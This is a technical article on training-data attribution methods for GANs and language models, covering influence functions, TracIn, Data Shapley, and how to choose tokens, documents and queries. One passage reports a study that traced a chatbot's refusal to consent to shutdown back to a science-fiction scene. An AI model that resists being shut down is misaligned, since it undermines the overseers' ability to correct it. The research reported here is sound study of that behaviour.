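# Explaining GANs and GPT-style language models through their training data

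## What instance attribution computes and what it takes for granted

Instance attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each training example contributed to it. Researchers also call this training data attribution, influence analysis or data valuation. The idea goes back to 1970s statistics, when Cook and others looked for the single observation that shifts a fitted regression line the most. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Much of the later work dealt with classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed set.

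The standard methods do not transfer cleanly to two kinds of generative model because of what the methods compute. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns random noise into new images. A GPT-style language model, named after OpenAI's series, produces text one word or piece of a word at a time. The demand for explanations is at least as strong for these models. An artist may want to know whether her paintings contributed to a generated picture, and a developer may want to find the web pages that contributed to a false statement about vaccines.

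### Which examples, as opposed to which features

Most explanations of a prediction show how much each part of the input mattered, such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a sentence. This is called feature attribution. Instance attribution points to training examples instead. *Exit Through the Training Data*, Brophy's 2020 survey, gives the example of a classifier that labels a picture of a dog as "cat" because there are cats in the background. Feature attribution would highlight the cats, while instance attribution would find training pictures of dogs with cats behind them that somebody had labelled "cat". A developer can fix those.

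Koh and Liang built a case in which only the training data explains a model's errors. They trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict whether a patient would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data originally included 24 young children, but before training they removed 20 who had not been readmitted, leaving four, three of whom had been. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see from its learned coefficients, since 14 other features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. When Koh and Liang scored each training patient's influence on the prediction for one misjudged child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

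### The leave-one-out effect

The plainest meaning of "this instance contributed to that output" is a counterfactual: take the instance away, train again and see what changes. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that training produces from all $n$ instances, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for those it produces without the instance $z$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the query, the number computed from the model that someone wants explained. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

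$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta).$$

In classifier work, $f$ is usually the loss on one test input, which grows as the model's prediction gets worse. If removing $z$ raises the loss, $z$ was helping and is called a proponent; if removing it lowers the loss, $z$ is called an opponent. Sign conventions vary. Koh and Liang's basic quantity is negative for a helpful instance, while *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score means the model would be less confident without the instance.

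Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every instance takes $n$ extra training runs, which is infeasible for a network that takes days to train once. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and the random seed can also change an instance's influence considerably. The effect therefore depends on the training set-up, and a photograph that matters in one run may hardly matter in another.

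### The influence function, step by step

Koh and Liang avoid the retraining by giving $z$ slightly more weight, rather than deleting it, and calculating how the optimum moves.

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on one instance $z$. Training minimises the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$, and $\hat\theta$ is the minimiser. If we add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to $z$, the new optimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$. Since $z$ already has weight $1/n$ in the average, setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes it.

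At the new optimum the gradient is zero:

$$0 = \nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon).$$

The shift $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ is small when $\epsilon$ is small, so a first-order expansion around the old optimum gives

$$0 \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \left[\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta.$$

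The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ vanishes, because $\hat\theta$ was the minimum of $R$. Write $H$ for $\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Solving for the shift gives

$$\Delta \approx -\left[H + \epsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\right]^{-1}\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

One more simplification remains. The $\epsilon$ inside the bracket contributes only terms of order $\epsilon^2$ and smaller, and Koh and Liang drop it:

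$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

With $\epsilon = -1/n$ this is an estimate of how far the parameters move when $z$ disappears. The chain rule turns it into an estimate of the leave-one-out effect on the query:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ is large for instances that the model fits badly, so outliers and mislabelled instances tend to score high. The gradient $\nabla f(\hat\theta)$ identifies the directions in parameter space that matter for the query. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the remaining data constrain the parameters. Where many other instances constrain them, removing one changes them little. Koh and Liang tested the effect of the inverse Hessian in a model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every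 training 7 counted as helpful for recognising a test 7, but many turned out to be harmful once it was included.

The scores can also differ greatly from visual similarity. In a dog-or-fish classifier built on the Inception network, some of the training images that most helped the model classify a picture of a fish were pictures of dogs.

### A worked example, and where the estimate falls short

For example, a model with a single parameter $\theta$ can fit the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 by minimising half the squared error, $L(z,\theta) = \frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The optimum is the mean, 3. Without the 6, the optimum is 2, so the true change in $\theta$ is $-1$.

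The influence function uses the gradient for the instance 6 at the optimum, which is $3 - 6 = -3$, and the second derivative of the average loss, which is 1. The estimated change is $\frac{1}{4} \times 1 \times (-3) = -0.75$, which is a quarter smaller in magnitude than the actual change.

The whole gap comes from the last simplification in the derivation. Deleting the 6 removes both its pull on the mean and its share of the curvature, which resists changes to the mean, but the final formula accounts only for the pull. Restoring the dropped term changes the Hessian from 1 to $1 - \frac{1}{4} = \frac{3}{4}$, and the estimate becomes $-0.75 / 0.75 = -1$, which is exact because the loss is quadratic.

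For a mean of $n$ numbers, the estimate is $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so the error is negligible with tens of thousands of instances. In a model with many parameters, however, the estimate for an unusual instance can fall well short of the true change even when the training set contains thousands of others, because that one instance can contribute most of the curvature in some direction.

The query introduces a second error. Suppose the query is the loss on a new observation, 2. Removing the 6 lowers this loss from $\frac{1}{2}$ to 0, a change of $-0.5$. The influence function again gives $-0.75$, which would make the loss $-0.25$, but a squared error can't be negative. The formula gets the direction right, since the 6 does hurt the prediction of a 2, but it gets the size wrong because it approximates a curved loss with a straight line.

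### Three other ways to score an instance

Representer points replace the counterfactual with a decomposition. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, treat a network as a last linear layer on top of a feature extractor that turns an input $x$ into a vector $\mathbf f$. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the squared size of the last layer's weights. Where the gradient with respect to those weights is zero, one can solve for the weights, and they turn out to be a weighted sum of the training instances' feature vectors. The score $\Phi$ that the network gives a class, before the last step converts scores into probabilities, then splits into one contribution per training instance:

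$$\Phi(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,\mathbf f_i^\top \mathbf f_t, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L(x_i,y_i)}{\partial \Phi(x_i)}.$$

A training instance contributes much if its features resemble those of the test input and the model could still reduce its loss on that instance. The method is fast: Brophy cites about 0.1 seconds per explanation on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after about seven seconds of preparation, against 267 seconds for influence functions. However, the explanation leaves out everything below the last layer. An existing network also needs its last layer refitted under the penalty first, so strictly speaking the explanation is about a slightly different model. For this reason, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) suggests that the method might count more as a property of how the model is built than as an explanation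 after the fact.

TracIn follows the training run itself. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single step of gradient descent on an instance $z$ with step size $\eta$. The step moves the parameters $w$ by $-\eta\nabla\ell(w,z)$, and to first order it lowers the loss on a test instance $z'$ by $\eta\,\nabla\ell(w,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w,z')$. Adding this up over every step that used $z$ gives its score. Nobody stores every step of a long run, so the practical version, TracInCP, makes do with $k$ saved checkpoints. Write $g_j(z)$ for the gradient of the loss on $z$ at checkpoint $j$, and $\eta_j$ for the step size in the stretch of training that led up to it. The score is then

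$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\eta_j\; g_j(z)^\top g_j(z').$$

TracIn does not use a Hessian. Garima and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels deliberately corrupted, and found more than 80% of the corrupted labels in the top fifth of its ranking. For influence functions and representer points, the top fifth contained less than half of them. The comparison used only the last layer for all three methods.

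TracIn, however, credits an instance only with the immediate result of its own steps and ignores how the later steps would have gone without it, so it does not estimate the leave-one-out effect. In the example with four numbers, if training starts at $\theta = 0$ and the query is again the loss on a 2, the initial gradients are $-6$ for the training instance 6 and $-2$ for the query. Their product is $+12$, so the 6 helps, because it pulls the estimate up towards 2. At the optimum the gradients are $-3$ and $+1$ and their product is $-3$, so the 6 hurts. The sign of the total therefore depends on which checkpoints go into the sum. Garima and colleagues saw a milder form of this on CIFAR-10, where an early checkpoint exposed more of the mislabelled deer and frogs and a later one more of the trucks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also names the choice of checkpoints as a source of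 inaccuracy.

Data Shapley changes the counterfactual. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, object to leave-one-out because it tests an instance against one background only, the complete remainder of the data. They average over all possible backgrounds. Let $V(S)$ be the performance score of a model trained on the subset $S$. The value of instance $i$ in the training set $D$ is

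$$\phi_i = C\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},$$

where $C$ is a constant, usually $1/n$. The formula comes from game theory, where Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. Ghorbani and Zou show that it is the only one, up to the constant, that meets three conditions: an instance that never changes the score gets zero, two instances that always add the same amount get the same value, and values add up when scores do. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits Jia and colleagues with bringing the Shapley value to data in the same year.

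The Shapley value can differ a good deal from the leave-one-out value. If $V$ is the fitted mean, set to 0 for the empty set, the Shapley value of the 6 is about 2.58, while removing it from the full set lowers the mean by 1. The difference comes from small subsets, where adding one large number moves the mean a long way. The exact sum runs over $2^{n-1}$ subsets for each instance and requires a correspondingly large number of training runs, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orderings of the data and stop adding instances once the score has levelled off. Even so, the method retrains a model many times.

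### What the methods assume

An ordinary classifier meets the conditions behind these formulas well enough that they are easy to overlook. There are four.

*The loss has one term per instance.* We can put a weight $\epsilon$ on $z$ only if the training loss contains a separate term $L(z,\theta)$. Representer points and TracIn also need this term, since both use the gradient of the loss on a single instance. Training on small batches is compatible with this requirement, because the gradient of a batch is the average of its members' gradients and TracIn can give each member its share. Leave-one-out retraining and Data Shapley require only that we can remove the instance and train on the remaining data.

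*There is one loss and one set of parameters.* The influence function and TracIn both multiply the gradient of the query by the gradient of the training instance, so both gradients must be taken with respect to the same parameters. The Hessian in the influence function must also be that of the loss that training minimised. Retraining methods do not need this assumption either. Ghorbani and Zou, for example, treat the training algorithm and the performance score as black boxes.

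*Training reached an optimum.* The derivation of the influence function dropped $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ because it is zero at an optimum. It then inverted the Hessian, which is safe at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction but may be impossible elsewhere. Representer points also require a precise stationary point, but only in the last layer. TracIn and the retraining methods do not assume this.

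Neural networks rarely satisfy this condition, and the evidence on how much that matters is mixed. Koh and Liang tested a small image network, with 2,616 parameters, that had not converged after 500,000 steps. They added a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it invertible, and the predicted changes in loss still correlated at 0.86 with the changes measured after further training. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results for larger networks, where scores depend on model size and training settings. It also describes a finding by Bae and colleagues that in deep networks the formula approximates roughly what removing the instance would do if the model had to keep its other predictions close to what they were, rather than the leave-one-out effect. If that is right, a score from an unconverged network is still informative, but about a counterfactual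 the user may not have had in mind.

*The test loss measures the behaviour of interest.* A classifier's loss on a test photograph is a good proxy for how strongly it favours the given label, which is normally what people want explained. Influence functions and TracIn can replace the loss with any quantity that is differentiable with respect to the parameters. Representer points explain only a class score, while Data Shapley accepts any score of the trained model. None of these methods tests whether the chosen quantity measures the behaviour of interest.

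| Condition | Influence function | Representer points | TracIn | Leave-one-out retraining, Data Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss term per instance | needed | needed | needed | not needed; the instance must be removable |
| One loss, one set of parameters | needed | needed | needed | not needed |
| Training at an optimum | needed, with an invertible Hessian | needed in the last layer, with a penalty on its weights | not needed | not needed |
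| A number that captures the behaviour | any differentiable one | class score only | any differentiable one | any |

### GANs and language models against the same list

Brophy reviewed most of these methods and listed generative models among the open problems. He wrote that existing approaches "typically have well-defined training instances and a straightforward model architecture". A language model is trained on finite sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), so it is unclear what counts as one training instance. A GAN's training depends on the generator's own images as well as real ones. He concluded that it was unclear how to apply any of the methods to such models.

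The diagnosis conflates two difficulties, and architecture is probably the lesser part of both. An influence function needs derivatives, regardless of how the layers that supply them are arranged. The difficulties come mainly from how GANs and GPT-style language models are trained.

A GAN consists of two networks with separate parameters. The generator $G$ takes a latent variable $u$, a vector of random numbers, and turns it into an image $G(u)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a probability that it came from the training set. Training alternates between them. In one step the discriminator's parameters change so that it rates real images higher and generated ones lower; in the next they stay fixed while the generator's parameters change so that its images get a higher rating. In the original version, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, both networks work on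 the same expression from opposite sides:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb E_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb E_{u}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(u))\right)\right].$$

Almost every assumption on the list fails for GANs. The real images $x$ appear only in the part of the objective that does not involve the generator, so the generator's loss has no term, and hence no direct gradient, for any of them. The two networks have separate parameters, which are trained toward opposing goals. Training aims at a balance between the networks rather than the minimum of a loss, and in practice people often stop when the pictures look good. The loss is also a poor measure of the output, because a generated face gets a high rating when it fools the current discriminator, and that rating can drop after the discriminator's next update.

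A GPT-style model is much closer to a classifier. It has one network, one set of parameters and one loss. Software splits the training text into tokens, joins the documents into a long stream and cuts the stream into context windows, fixed-length runs that the model processes at once. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens before it in the window. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, averaged over positions:

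$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

To generate text, the software starts with the user's prompt, draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Brophy remarks that one can see such a model as a classifier applied repeatedly, with the vocabulary as its labels.

The algebra of the influence function therefore works in theory, but with billions of parameters the Hessian needs heavy approximation. The assumption of convergence is weaker, since developers usually stop training a large language model well before its loss reaches a minimum. The query poses a different problem. Deng and colleagues list the negative log-likelihood as a common choice for language models, but it measures how probable a string is under the model, not whether the string is true or whose style it imitates.

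The remaining condition is the one Brophy put first. A language model's loss does split into separate terms, one for each token, and each term also depends on the text before that token. The formula doesn't determine how to group these terms. They can be added up by sentence, context window, document or website, and each grouping gives a valid influence score for a different object.

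## Choosing what counts as one training instance in text

Computing influence scores for a language model requires deciding which tokens' loss terms to group into one training instance. Articles, paragraphs and websites are the natural candidates, but training software does not keep any of them whole.

### How documents become context windows

The software often marks the end of each document with a special token before cutting the stream of documents into context windows. Each parameter update uses a batch of these windows.

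Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, illustrate this with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a window of 8 tokens. The cuts fall after every eighth token, regardless of what the text says there:

| Window | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | document 1, tokens 1–8 |
| 2 | document 1, tokens 9–14; document 2, tokens 1–2 |
| 3 | document 2, tokens 3–7; document 3, tokens 1–3 |
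| 4 | document 3, tokens 4–5; all of documents 4 and 5 |

Three of the five documents span two windows, and three of the four windows hold text from more than one document.

When the model predicts a token, it can use only earlier tokens from the same window. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, a page gives the name and dates of a conference and then its venue in Vienna, but the page is split into two windows between the dates and the venue. Neither window contains both the conference's name and its location, so the model cannot learn the location from this page. A window can also contain text from unrelated documents. Unless the software blocks attention between them (attention is the mechanism through which the model uses earlier tokens), the model predicts the opening of one document with the end of the previous one as context.

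Ding and colleagues propose cutting only documents longer than a window, then fitting the pieces together to leave little empty space. In the example this still takes four windows, but only the 14-token document is cut. On a large web corpus with windows of 2,048 tokens, their method needed 0.0024% more windows than simple joining. Models trained this way did better on several kinds of task, with a relative gain of 4.7% on reading comprehension. Packing the same documents differently can therefore produce a different model.

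This also complicates the leave-one-out effect. If we delete document 2 and rerun the simple procedure, document 3 moves forward in the stream, and the cut falls after its second token instead of its third. The model then predicts the third token without any context, whereas before it used the two preceding tokens. Retraining measures the effect of removing document 2 together with the effects of all such shifts. The influence function holds every other loss term fixed, so it estimates only the effect of removing document 2.

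Developers remove duplicates, so the text in the stream may also differ from what people originally wrote. The preprocessing for the Latin language model in *LAMB* (2026) removed repeated paragraphs within texts, and a later pass over the whole corpus removed another 18 million sequences. If deduplication keeps a shared passage in only one of two editions, only that edition can receive a score for it.

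### Removing a token has two effects

Because each token's loss term also depends on the tokens before it, a token $x_k$ enters the loss on a window in two ways: the model learns to predict it, and the model also learns to use it when predicting later tokens. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separate the two roles by writing the targets $y$ and the context $c$ as different sequences:

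$$L(\theta; c, y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}).$$

In ordinary training, the context and the targets come from the same unaltered text. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, an older OpenAI model, from scratch on nine billion tokens and replaced about 10% of the tokens in the context, the targets or both. Some replacements were random, while others were words that a language model generated to fit the preceding text.

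Plausible replacements raised the loss on clean text less than random ones did when they served as targets, but more when they served as context. A token's own loss therefore poorly predicted its effect on the rest of the training. Leaving out the loss terms at the corrupted positions did not reduce the rise in loss from plausible replacements, even when those positions were known exactly. Marking the positions in the input removed about 40% of that rise.

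"Removing a token" can therefore mean several things. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares omitting the token's loss term, which keeps the token as context, with replacing the token with a placeholder, which makes the surrounding text less coherent. *Surprise Masking* (2026) also tries blocking attention to the token and discarding every example that contains it. These are different counterfactuals, so their results may differ.

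The usual token score corresponds to none of them. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, take training sequences of 512 tokens as their instances. The network applies the same weights at every position, so the gradient for a sequence $z$ is a sum of one contribution $r_t$ per position, and its influence splits in the same way:

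$$\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = \sum_t r_t, \qquad s_t = \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} r_t.$$

The scores $s_t$ add up to the score of the sequence. If the query $f$ is the loss on the generated text, a positive score means the sequence made that text more likely.

However, $r_t$ is the part of the gradient that arises at position $t$, not the gradient of the loss on token $t$. $r_t$ depends on earlier tokens through the activations, and on later tokens because the gradients of their losses flow back through position $t$. In the phrase "President George Washington", the model predicts "George" at the position of "President", so a visualisation highlights "President". Grosse and colleagues also warn that a network might gather information about a sentence at a punctuation mark, which would then score highly even if erasing it made little difference. They gained little insight from the signs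 of individual token scores.

They also tried to define the effect of erasing a token directly. When the token was a target, they set its loss term to zero. When it was context, they set the vector representing it to zero, but they did not find this definition satisfying.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a different score, the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that two updated copies of the model give to a training token. This score identifies the tokens whose predictions changed most, but it does not measure how each token, as context, affects the prediction of later tokens. Because it is an absolute value, it also does not show the direction of the change.

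### What each unit is good for

Most attribution research scores individual samples, according to Deng and colleagues, but some studies score tokens, groups of samples or whole domains. In text, a "sample" can be a window, a passage or a document.

| Unit | What it makes computable | Question it answers | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Scores that add up to those of larger units | Where in this text does the signal lie? | The score is not the effect of deleting the token |
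| Context window | The same loss and gradient as in training | Which piece of training input mattered? | The cuts are arbitrary, and a window can mix unrelated documents |
| Passage | Scores for text short enough to read and judge | Which paragraph mattered? | Scored alone, a passage lacks the context it had in training |
| Document | The effect of removing an item with a known origin | Which web page or article mattered? | Long and short documents are hard to compare |
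| Cluster of near-copies | The effect of removing every version of a text | Did the output depend on this text in any version? | The similarity threshold decides what belongs to the cluster |
| Source or author | The effect of leaving out a newspaper or a person's work | How much did this contributor matter? | Volume can dominate, and quotations elsewhere stay in the corpus |

A window is the easiest unit to justify mathematically, because it is what the model processed. It is often the least useful to a person, because people don't publish or license text in stretches of 2,048 tokens. Documents are more useful to people but harder to justify mathematically. Researchers often score a document by feeding it to the trained model by itself, so its opening tokens have no context, although in training they may have followed the end of another document.

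For clusters and sources, adding up the members' scores takes little computation. Deng and colleagues note that work on groups often assumes this is valid. It can fail even in the earlier example of fitting the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Removing the 3 leaves the mean unchanged and removing the 6 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 1.5. Near-copies are a harder case, because each copy can score close to zero as long as the others remain.

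### From token scores to document scores

In a packed stream, every token has the same weight in the loss. Removing a document removes the loss terms for all its tokens, so the sum of its token scores is the natural first-order estimate of the leave-one-out effect. The mean measures influence per token, which gives short and long documents the same total weight. Other rules keep only the strongest part of the text. *DataDignity* (2026), for example, splits long documents into chunks at sentence boundaries and gives each document the score of its highest-scoring chunk.

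These rules can rank the same documents in opposite orders. Suppose document A has one token that scores 9 and 999 tokens that score −0.005 each, while document B has 1,000 tokens that score 0.005 each. The sum is 9 − 4.995 = 4.005 for A and 5 for B, so B ranks first. The mean gives the same order because the documents are equally long. If we average only the ten highest scores, A gets 0.8955 and B gets 0.005, so A ranks first.

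Both rankings are valid, but for different purposes. The sum is the right estimate of which document's removal would change the output more, and it should include the many slightly negative tokens in A. The ten highest scores are more useful for finding the document that contains a specific piece of evidence. The sum is also sensitive to small systematic errors. An error of 0.001 per token in A's 999 small scores would shift its total by 0.999, enough to reverse the order.

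Changing the unit can also reverse the ranking, even if we always sum the token scores. If we cut both documents into 500-token windows, A's window with the high-scoring token gets 9 − 2.495 = 6.505, and its other window gets −2.5. Each of B's windows gets 2.5. A window from A now ranks first, although B still has the higher total.

### A test with invented facts

Finding out which rule works best requires knowing which documents a model learned a fact from. To make this known, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. One task used made-up functions that each return the same value for every input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 50 documents about each function, in genres such as tutorials and test suites. The questions, such as "The output of f2(67) is", used wording that did not appear in these documents.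 In the other task, the model learned invented sorting rules, for example that a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue and one without it goes to the Cedar queue.

If $N$ documents state a fact, a perfect method ranks all of them in its top $N$. Yu and colleagues report recall, the share of those documents that a method ranks in its top $N$.

Recall fell as more documents stated the same fact. Recall for TRAK, an influence estimator that works with compressed gradients, dropped from 0.88 with one document per function to 0.07 with 50. Recall for EK-FAC, the influence function approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, dropped from 0.70 to 0.45.

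Yu and colleagues then added a distractor for every document about a function. Each distractor was a single line in the exact format of the test questions, but about a different function. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero, and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. BM25, a standard word-matching formula, still averaged 0.96, because the function names were distinctive words that appeared in both the questions and the right documents.

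Their explanation is that the evidence lies in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it with hundreds of irrelevant scores. They therefore average only the $k$ highest token scores, with $k = 10$ in the main comparison.

They also change the loss from which they compute the gradients. The ordinary training loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, also known as cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues replace it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradients of the two losses are related by

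$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

When the model predicts a token with probability 0.99, the ordinary loss shrinks that token's gradient by a factor of 100, and that token may be the one that states the fact. In a document about one of the sorting rules, switching from the ordinary loss to the log-odds moved the highest scores from the names of items to the words for the queues, and the document rose from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12.

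The table gives average recall for EK-FAC and for Grad-Dot, a simpler method that multiplies the gradients without a Hessian.

| Task and method | Ordinary loss: mean | Ordinary loss: sum | Ordinary loss: top 10 | Log-odds: mean | Log-odds: sum | Log-odds: top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
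| With distractors, Grad-Dot | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules, Grad-Dot | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Across six methods, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. But the table suggests that dilution explains only part of the gain. For the functions without distractors, the new loss nearly solves the task however the scores are combined. With distractors, replacing the mean with the sum raises EK-FAC under the new loss from 0.18 to 0.99, which leaves almost nothing for the top-10 rule to improve. The sum includes all the irrelevant tokens, so they cannot have been the main problem there. The main problem was dividing by length, which favours a distractor of about 12 tokens over a real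 document of about 250 by a factor of roughly twenty. Yu and colleagues describe this effect in their appendix.

EK-FAC under the ordinary loss gives the clearest evidence for dilution. For the functions without distractors, where all documents have similar lengths, keeping only the top ten tokens raises EK-FAC's recall from 0.59 to 0.89, while the sum does no better than the mean.

A method with high recall finds the documents that state a fact, but removing those documents may not change the model's answer. Yu and colleagues tested removal on FTRACE-TREX, an existing dataset of about 1.56 million short training examples. They chose 50 facts that a fine-tuned model knew, removed the 11,522 examples that a method ranked highest, and trained again. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered accuracy on the 50 facts by 30 percentage points with the ordinary loss and by 44 with the log-odds,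 or 46 if only the top ten tokens counted. For TRAK, switching to the log-odds increased the drop from 8 points to 40.

Changing the loss therefore helped on both kinds of test, while the top-10 rule hardly mattered on FTRACE-TREX. Yu and colleagues suggest that the rule's usefulness depends on how widely the score is spread over a document. The examples in FTRACE-TREX come from single sentences, so their scores were probably not diluted much.

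Removing every example that the dataset marks as stating one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. The model seems to have learned a general pattern of answers from many of the examples that mattered more, since removing the log-odds selections also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type, by 8 to 15 points. A method can therefore be right about the effect of removal and still score badly on recall. This may have happened with the distractors, since each one ends in the same answer as the document it accompanies and could have made that answer more likely.

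The results also do not settle how to choose $k$. In real use there are no known answers to tune it on, and the sorting rules seemed to need a larger $k$ than the functions did. The test questions all had one-token answers. Because Yu and colleagues trained on separate documents, their experiments do not show how well the rules work on documents that packing has split or mixed.

### Does text have a well-defined instance?

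Brophy's doubt about what counts as one training instance in text is justified insofar as the text itself doesn't settle the matter, but researchers can still define an instance precisely enough for mathematics. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) did so in *VaultGemma*, for a Google model with one billion parameters. They trained it with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training instance can affect the finished model. That guarantee requires an exact definition of an instance, so they chose a sequence of 1,024 tokens, counted after the software had sampled and packed the documents.

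The definition is precise, but it protects individual sequences, which is not what most people would want protected. One sequence can hold several documents, and one document can span several sequences. The sampling could also draw the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate instances. Someone whose letter fills three sequences, or appears in the corpus seven times, therefore gets weaker protection than the stated figure suggests.

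Influence scores depend on the chosen unit in the same way, but their dependence is easier to check. Once the token scores are computed, adding them up by window, passage and document takes almost no extra computation. If the top-ranked source changes with each unit, the ranking reflects the choice of unit at least as much as the training data.

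## Choosing the output and the counterfactual to explain

A language model samples its answer at random from many possible ones, whereas a classifier gives the same photograph the same label every time. The training data shaped the probabilities of those possible answers, and several different numbers can serve as the query, the quantity to be explained, for the same answer.

### The probability of a text or a token

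The usual query is the log-probability of the whole response. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$f(\theta) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applies this query to a dialogue in which a chatbot refuses to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences mostly just shared short strings of words with the dialogue. A fine-tuned model wrote the chatbot's replies, but the scores came from pretrained models, so they explain the probability that the pretrained models assigned to another model's text.

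This query depends on the exact wording. A chatbot can refuse in thousands of ways, and a document could make refusals more likely in general while making this particular sentence less likely. Tokens also contribute unequally to the gradient, because Yu and colleagues' factor of $1-p$ applies to the query as well as to the training documents. A token that the model predicted with probability 0.99 adds little, so most of the gradient may come from an unusual adjective and very little from the refusal itself.

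A question with a one-token answer, as in the tests by Yu and colleagues, avoids the problem of wording. For a single token, it makes no difference to an influence function whether the query is the probability, its logarithm or the log-odds. Their gradients with respect to the parameters differ only by a constant factor, so they rank all training documents identically. The logit, the raw score $s_y$ that the network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, can produce a different ranking, because

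$$\nabla\log p(y) = \nabla s_y - \sum_v p(v)\,\nabla s_v.$$

A document that raises the scores of all tokens equally raises the logit but leaves the probability unchanged.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much this choice matters when the explanation uses parts of the input instead of training data. Rankings of the prompt's words by the logit and by the log-probability had a rank correlation of 0.57. The log-probability and the probability agreed even less, at 0.47, because Nguyen's method adds up gradients along a path on which the probability changes. TracIn can have the same problem because it adds up gradients from several checkpoints, but an influence function avoids it by using a single set of parameters.

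### One answer against another

Developers often investigate an answer because it is wrong, and they want the model to give the right one. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, point out that making a wrong answer less likely does not necessarily achieve this. With two classes, whatever probability one loses the other gains. In text, it can go to any of countless other wrong answers. They therefore compare the wrong answer $\hat y$ with a human correction $y$:

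$$f(\theta) = \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

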